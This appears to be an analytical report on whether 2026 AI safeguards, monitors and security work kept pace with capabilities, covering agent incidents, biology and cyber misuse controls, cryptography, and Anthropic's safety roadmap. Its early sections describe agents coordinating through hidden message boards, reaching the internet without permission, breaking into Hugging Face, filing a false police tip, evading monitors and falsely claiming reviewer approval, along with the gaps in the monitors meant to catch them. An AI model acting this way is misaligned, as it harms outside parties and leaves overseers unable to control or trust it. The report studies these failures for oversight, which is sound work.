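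Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for wider signs of this kind of erosion. It calls an agent "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In May 2026 the institute described how catching such behaviour might become harder, and it has since tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

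### What Anthropic measures

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that developers publish figures on how well they oversee agents inside their own companies. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the proposal with agents' tendency to pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents. Anthropic uses three measures. Coverage is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, review latency is how long review takes, and the escalation rate reflects how often the system steps in.

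A Korean summary of the proposal, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), reports that in August coverage was 100 percent, the system blocked one in 50,000 actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform alone.

Full coverage is an achievement at that scale, but it doesn't show how much the monitor catches, since a monitor that never blocked anything could also have 100 percent coverage. A low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely do anything harmful or that the monitor rarely notices when they do. According to the Korean summary, outsiders would need the monitor's detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent red-teaming to check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to place outside evaluators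 in the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'.

A developer can record an agent's action long before noticing it, as an incident from July shows. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On one page, the model filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved homicide. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that this happened on July 18 and that Anthropic discovered it in its own logs on September 28, 72 days later.

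The tip did little harm, because the police system treated it as spam. The tip also predates the August coverage figure, so it does not contradict that figure. But Anthropic's response suggests that the company was not confident that its monitors would detect such behaviour. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the same disclosure covered other unintended actions, including visa forms that Claude models filed during tests.

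### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents did far more damage in the same month when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another during their hacking test. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
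|---|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file | Nobody acted on it |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw instances of both |
| July 4 to 5 | Heavy activity by agents put an internal service out of action | OpenAI's security team opened an incident |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI had rebuilt the service | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests |
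| July 11 to 12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and extended their access | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal networks | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked |
| July 19 | Agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 to 21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

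OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. Their repairs erased the board as a side effect, and the tests continued. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes another missed warning from mid-June, when researchers say OpenAI's agents used an obscure German wiki to share answers. The agents' activity there fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, so the company could react quickly to a single case without recognising the pattern.

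Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside investigators who examined the attack for METR, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

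The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. Some noted that attacking another company was arguably unauthorised and then went ahead, while others refused to take part. OpenAI had monitors that could read this reasoning. Before the incident, it used them on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

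That calculation is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test of the monitor. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, an advantage the monitor would not have against something new. The outside investigators also had trouble reading the record, even when they knew what had happened. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

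### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, uses tools in training or evaluation. For models at the level of Astra, the rule covers every use that involves tools. The monitors can automatically page researchers and security engineers. After the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

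This is a large improvement on eight days. Still, the agents on the message board sent more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could exchange over 250 more before the deadline passed. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. It has also isolated its test environments more strictly and begun training models to stop when a task is broken, which addresses one cause of the attack instead of relying only on detection.

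Agents escaped from a test environment again despite these changes. OpenAI disclosed the escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). Researchers had warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not be enough as agents become more capable.

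An incident during AISI's testing shows that a quicker response is possible. *What Frontier Agents Do When the Guardrails Come Off* describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. According to that account, AISI noticed unusual network traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. The project's maintainer had rejected the code, and investigators found no resulting harm. Ordinary network monitoring provided the warning, so it is worth keeping alongside monitors that depend on what a model writes.

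### What tests had predicted and what they had missed

In its pilot assessment of four developers in February and March 2026, METR had already found the kind of gap that OpenAI's agents went through. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises METR's conclusion that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they pursue their own goals without permission. A researcher who looked for weaknesses inside Anthropic found computing jobs that no monitor covered and monitors that models could easily trick.

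But METR's researcher also found that frontier models were very bad at important parts of the process. A few months later, many agents working together did something no single agent could have done. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that one agent coordinated hundreds of others. Testing one agent on one task would not reveal this ability. The July agents were also newer models, so progress since March may explain part of the difference.

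Tests and field data agree more closely on whether agents misbehave at all. Schoen and colleagues had already seen covert actions by o3 in tests. In August, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe evasion of monitoring and severe overstatement of success, each in about 2 percent of sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

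Even a 2 percent rate matters because companies run so many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If 10,000 agents each had a 2 percent chance of severely evading their monitors, about 200 would do so, and a single message from one of them could draw in others.

Measured rates also leave out failures that nobody detected. If Zhang's method caught only half of the severe cases, the true rates would be about 4 percent. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, so test results can understate failures. Field evidence depends on whether anyone has looked for failures. The Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that Anthropic searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face and discovered that its own models had broken into companies from test environments, and that Meta then found similar cases. Before those searches, the lack of known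 incidents at either company was weak evidence that its agents were behaving well.

### Behind on coverage, and still behind on detection

Oversight of long-running agents was behind by July 2026. OpenAI was using agents that could pursue a harmful course for days across several organisations' systems, and no developer had shown beforehand that it could detect and stop such agents in time. The later calculation partly supports the view that OpenAI's monitor was good enough and the company had not switched it on. But the ahead-or-behind rule requires the monitor to pass its test before the agents are in use, and this evidence came afterwards.

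Monitoring coverage has since improved a great deal. Anthropic reported full coverage in August, and OpenAI extended its monitoring to the kind of test that went wrong. Detection lags behind coverage. In October Anthropic was still working to confirm that its monitoring could reliably catch unintended actions, while it continued to use agents throughout the company.

Developers could test their monitors without a scientific breakthrough. They could have red teams plant harmful actions in ordinary agent work, including some that several agents carry out together, and publish the share that the monitors caught and how long it took to stop them. They would have to repeat the test before the first internal use of each new model, because a monitor that works well on one model's reasoning may detect much less from the next model's.

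## Biological and cyber misuse, where capability and safeguard can be dated

The monitors described so far are meant to catch agents that do harm nobody asked for. Developers need other safeguards for when people ask a model for help with something harmful. In biology and computer security, enough of the record is public to tell whether the safeguard or the dangerous capability came first.

### Biology: a precaution before the evidence

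Anthropic started work on its ASL-3 protections before any of its models needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Anthropic's most recent model, did not require them, but the company saw a growing risk that upcoming models would. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as the first model under ASL-3. It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 standard, which relies on training the model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and on protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves.

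At the time, Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its policy required the stronger protections for any model not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold. Under a rule like this, a slow or ambiguous test leaves the safeguard on instead of delaying it. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

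The best evidence on whether these precautions came early is a laboratory trial that began five weeks after the release of Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off (77 people). For eight weeks, each person worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

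Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. But the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often suggested the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

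The trial makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one because so few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a trial of this size would have missed that increase almost two times in three.

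The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because newer systems make fewer errors and people are learning to use them better. In the trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. The paper appeared six months after the last session and six days before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

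Anthropic treated a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His earlier review of Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had narrowed the threshold to whether a model can replace scarce human experts, so a model that made a novel weapon possible in another way might not count.

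In 2025, Anthropic could switch on ASL-3 early, as a precaution, because it had a stronger set of protections ready. That precaution would also be harder to repeat for novel weapons, because Anthropic has no finished next level of protections to switch on when a test is inconclusive.

### Cyber: a model held back for defenders

Anthropic had the reverse problem with Mythos Preview. The model's dangerous ability was plain, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. Anthropic therefore restricted access. Nolan (2026) reported on April 7 that the company was giving the model to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software.

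| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to defenders |
| May 22 | Anthropic reports that it and about 50 partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| July | Microsoft fixes a record 622 flaws in one monthly update |
| October 6 | Anthropic opens its strongest models to more security teams, after vetting them |
| November 13 | The number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passes 100,000, more than double the total for 2025 |
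| December 2 | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses in some cryptography |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that unreleased models were involved |

By October, Anthropic also had filters in place. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most security work on its general models, with three levels of wider access for vetted professionals. In a 50-task test on Opus 5.5, reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), the filters stopped every task at the first prompt for ordinary users, 46 for vetted defenders and none for approved red teams, whose version of the model completed 34.

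Filters this broad also hinder security teams, who look for the same flaws as attackers in order to fix them. Vetting users helps, but it only controls who can use Anthropic's models. Once other people have equally capable models, software is safe only if someone has already repaired it. The tool that has to come first is therefore society's capacity to repair software, and most of that capacity lies outside the AI companies.

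### How repair compares with discovery

To repair a flaw, someone has to confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers, write a patch, and get users to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster than these steps. The public can follow this best for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. In the table, the May figures for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

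| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by AI, most of them unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |

In those five months, AI found 28 possible flaws for every one maintainers patched. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Some critics have made the record look worse than it is. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between September 8 and November 2. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, used a narrower count that leaves out many patches, as Cornelißen points out. Anthropic's wider count stood at 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers issued about 208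 patches in those eight weeks. Even at that rate, the existing queue would take more than three years to clear.

The queue also makes the danger look greater than it is. Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck found only two that had been exploited. But that figure comes from a period when few attackers had a model as good as the defenders', and it may not hold once more attackers have one.

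People fix code much faster when it is their own. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day, while open-source maintainers have patched three or four a day from Anthropic's reports. The maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Many of them are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, far more than its open-source scans did, but they often patch their own software without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws are left.

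More staff can speed up repair, within limits. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. They also describe a run of outages in November, including at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, as a sign that hurried patches may be breaking things. Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause. But even with AI, airlines and banks still have to test a patch before they can install it.

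### Cryptography: the replacement exists but few have finished installing it

While a patch can fix a programming mistake in one product, a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method forces everyone who uses the method to switch to another. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found such mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and begun adding safeguards so that their models would not help develop new attacks.

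The companies and the government agree that the public faces no immediate threat. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies wrote that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. Outsiders can't check this, since neither the companies nor the agencies have published which methods are weak. The companies are also withholding the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long the weaknesses were known before the public warning. The warning itself was confusing, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting messages that rattled markets.

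One safety tool existed before the new weaknesses were found. Governments had already adopted standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies report that the weaknesses do not affect them. Sandberg described replacing the older cryptography as a race against quantum computers, but the replacement turned out to be needed against AI as well.

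Installing the replacement takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to install it in their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. A US executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the main parts of the most important systems, and 2035 for federal agencies to finish (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies support a faster change (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

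Even these dates may be too late to protect secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, and switching to new encryption won't protect data they have already copied. If a file has to stay secret for ten years and an organisation needs four years to change its encryption, the organisation would have to start 14 years before anyone could break the old method.

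The replacement may not be permanent either. A few days before the government's warning, Anthropic published theoretical results on structured lattices, which underlie some of the new standards. The company found no practical consequences for today's systems, but wrote that the results lowered its long-term confidence in these methods. The agencies left the standards unchanged, which is sensible while the known weaknesses are in the older methods. Organisations would still benefit from installing the new encryption in a way that lets them replace it again.

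### How long a restricted model buys

Anthropic can filter requests and vet users because its models run on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither, and it can't withdraw the model later. A safeguard on one company's service therefore protects only until an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability.

Estimates of that interval vary. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average gap at about three months, measured on its capabilities index. Both estimates are more than a year old, and both concern general ability. An open model could match a closed one on an index and still be much worse, or better, at finding flaws.

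A three-month gap starting from the announcement of Mythos Preview would have ended in July 2026, and a one-year gap would end in April 2027. Neither is long enough for open-source maintainers to patch the flaws already reported to them. By April 2027, at their recent pace, they would have patched about 1,200 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November. A year might be enough for Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their own encryption, but not for the federal government to replace its own.

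The interval can also end without an open model, if another developer reaches a similar capability and its safeguards fail. On August 7, four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had safeguards too, but each additional developer has to get its own safeguards right.

The interval is still worth using. Willison (2026) supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and expected that such abilities would not stay rare for long. A head start of even a few months lets defenders search for flaws with the better model first, and a patch to one widely used program protects everyone who installs it. Defenders can also fix the most damaging flaws first, so fixing a quarter of those found could remove well over a quarter of the risk.

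Searching for more flaws would add little at this point. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Money for reviewers and maintainers would probably do more good. Cornelißen's much smaller project checks every finding and supplies proof before it contacts a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. Cornelißen has a stake in the comparison, but it is consistent with maintainers' complaints about unchecked reports.

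Safeguards in biology also lose force once open-weight models catch up. By either of Epoch AI's estimates, an open-weight model had probably matched Opus 4's general ability by May 2026, and Anthropic's filters do not apply to it. The novice trial suggests that a model this capable offers only modest help, so the lack of filters may not matter much. It would matter a great deal for an open-weight model as capable as those Anthropic now treats as past the threshold. Preparation also takes longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because people can't be protected against a new disease as easily as a browser can be patched.

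### Why biology came closer to the intended order

In biology, the safeguard was probably ahead of the capability in mid-2025. Anthropic had ASL-3 running on the day it released Opus 4, and the later trial found no large benefit to novices from models of that generation. But the filters did not run on Anthropic's contractor platforms until April 2026. This comparison also doesn't cover novel weapons.

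In computer security, safeguards lagged behind capabilities from February 24, 2026, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The filters Anthropic tested in October came too late for that model, and repair still lags.

Much of the difference comes from who had to act. Anthropic could build and switch on its biological safeguards alone, and few customers lost anything they needed, because few have a legitimate reason to ask about weapons. Securing software requires thousands of companies, agencies and volunteers to act, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers also stops many of the people fixing flaws. A novice in biology also has to do difficult work by hand, which gives others time to respond. A model that finds a software flaw can often exploit it without that delay.

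Developers also had more warning in biology. They expected the danger and prepared for it while models were still weak, whereas models' ability to find software flaws grew very quickly from one model to the next. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If biological ability jumped by as much between two models, a developer that waited for its tests to confirm the danger would have about as little time to prepare.

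## One company's safety roadmap set against the arrival of automated research

A developer can prepare for sudden jumps in AI ability by setting dates for its safety work before tests show the work is urgent. Anthropic has done this since February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it logs changes to its goals. Outsiders can therefore compare the dates with the arrival of automated AI research. Anthropic expected to have met most of the goals by then.

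### How the roadmap works

Anthropic sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, each with a target date. For many goals, it also states how confident it is of succeeding. Its scaling policy describes them as public goals, "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change them, but promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

Anthropic set the dates partly to coordinate its own staff. Many of the goals need work from several departments that report to different managers, and the company hopes a public deadline will make them cooperate. It believes an earlier version of its policy helped staff work together in this way on the ASL-3 protections.

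All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the whole roadmap. The public version leaves out trade secrets and details that might help attackers. These omissions are reasonable for a list of security weaknesses, but they make it hard for outsiders to judge how ambitious a security goal is.

### The record from February to October

The table combines the current roadmap with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

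| Goal | Original target | Position on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Choose and start unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| First phase of a study of isolated networks | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
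| Policy proposals for managing risk across the industry | July 1, 2026 | Logged as complete on July 8 |
| Prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Built |
| Alignment assessments and checks on training data | October 1, 2026 | Retired, partly met |
| Automated red-teaming of the biological and chemical filters | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open |
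| Monitoring of all critical AI development work | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Broad strengthening of internal security | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Automated red-teaming is the clearest success. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February it set a goal of building a method that would match or beat the programme's hundreds of participants, though it was only moderately confident of succeeding. It then compared its system with the best human entry on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other, taking one or two days where the human contests took weeks to months.

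The result covers only the filters for biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Anthropic has not yet published the full account it plans. The result also measures how good the attack is rather than how well the filters hold. A better attack makes the filters safer only if Anthropic fixes the weaknesses it exposes, and a capable adversary could build a similar system.

The study of isolated networks went less smoothly. An isolated network has no ordinary connection to the outside, so someone who breaks into a company's other computers can't simply copy model weights from it. Anthropic wanted to build a small imitation of such a network to learn how much it would slow researchers down. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so staff could work on its broader security goal. It also wrote that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within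 one to two years, the period in which powerful AI might arrive.

The postponement was defensible, since a thief will use an ordinary weakness if there is one. By October, however, Anthropic had built prototype environments and begun introducing some of the necessary controls, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had mostly left out the physical security controls that the project was meant to include. If the study made the company more optimistic, the postponement also delayed that change of view.

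Anthropic met some parts of its alignment goal. It kept an up-to-date public version of Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It also tested its arguments for alignment on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but less extensively than it had planned. Interpretability was supposed to provide evidence that behavioural tests could not. Anthropic reports that all its recent system cards use interpretability evidence, but does not say whether this evidence goes beyond what behavioural tests can show. The signs of unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6 suggest that it sometimes does.

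Anthropic also stopped its routine check of training data against the Constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. That could mean the data were clean or that both methods overlooked the same faults. Anthropic could have tested which was true by planting faults in the data and counting how many the check caught. In December, its chief science officer wrote that flawed training environments had contributed to some recent incidents, so some faults had got through.

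Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor guide to the results. It had high confidence in the part of the alignment goal that included red-teaming, which fell short, and moderate confidence in the automated jailbreak finder, which arrived almost three months early. Two cases are too few to show whether its confidence is generally too high or too low, but publishing these statements is still worthwhile because a longer record would let outsiders check.

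### Security that was due after the capability

Anthropic wrote in February that its systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, including the security projects, red-teaming, attack investigations, policy proposals, monitoring and alignment audits. The list left out its broadest security goal, which was due in July 2027, so even on schedule that work could finish months after the capability arrived.

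How much security a developer needs depends on the attacker it has to stop. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains several of them. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop organised criminals or insiders. Level 4, which Anthropic's industry recommendation calls for, should withstand a state's routine operations but not its most determined effort. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target.

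In practice, Anthropic thinks level 4 means that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing a model or secretly changing it. For automated research, it also requires that nobody in the company, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access, be able to get around the rules on how people use its models. Meeting this condition means dividing up access and monitoring the people who have it.

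Anthropic's goal for July 2027 is only to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, and that a few might have begun work on level 4. That guess is consistent with Anthropic's stated current aim of protecting weights against most attackers.

Level 5 is much further away. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities with strictly separated systems and some links that physically carry data in only one direction. A developer can't add all of this in the weeks after a test result.

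Protecting weights also leaves much of what automated research produces unprotected. A discovery about how to train models may exist in code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal it in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge. A thief with the method but not the weights would still have to train a model, but the method might let them do so much sooner.

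### How METR measured the acceleration

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

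METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, 12 months now produce roughly as much progress as 23 months did before.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR estimated a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

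The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. But the baseline also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI credits with an earlier acceleration across the field. Mowshowitz notes that the case is weaker for public models alone, because their scores could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less likely.

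METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks other factors influenced the first months. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon be able to.

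Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and the public can't see the analysis behind that finding.

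METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. These disclosures make the assessment more credible, but they don't replace the missing evidence.

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold

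Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's public report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Later in November, Anthropic decided, based on what it expected of future models, that it had met the threshold.

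Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling what researchers can do. If more compute and better algorithms each normally make models three times as effective in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold. If compute still contributed only a factor of three, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

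Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the rate with the same compute then requires nine times the labour. Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times, but raises it to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Staff at Anthropic informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

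The agreement is striking but not strong confirmation, because the formula is very simple and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. The answer is also sensitive to METR's figure. With a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives about three times the labour before allowing for harder ideas. Cotra's tenfold estimate no longer holds in that case, though AI must still be helping researchers by more than the headline figure, as she argues.

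Anthropic's public statements had been less alarming. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, although Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold with them.

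### What developers report about automated research

Despite the acceleration, AI doesn't run Anthropic's research. The company said in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026), which implies that people still lead most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI taking on a growing share of development, but not yet a system that can design its own successor without people. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year.

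Anthropic estimated that safety work used only 6 percent of its AI research compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. In Gan's model of a takeoff, safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. If the two figures use the same categories, Anthropic was below even that share. One week may not be typical, and much safety work needs more staff time than compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

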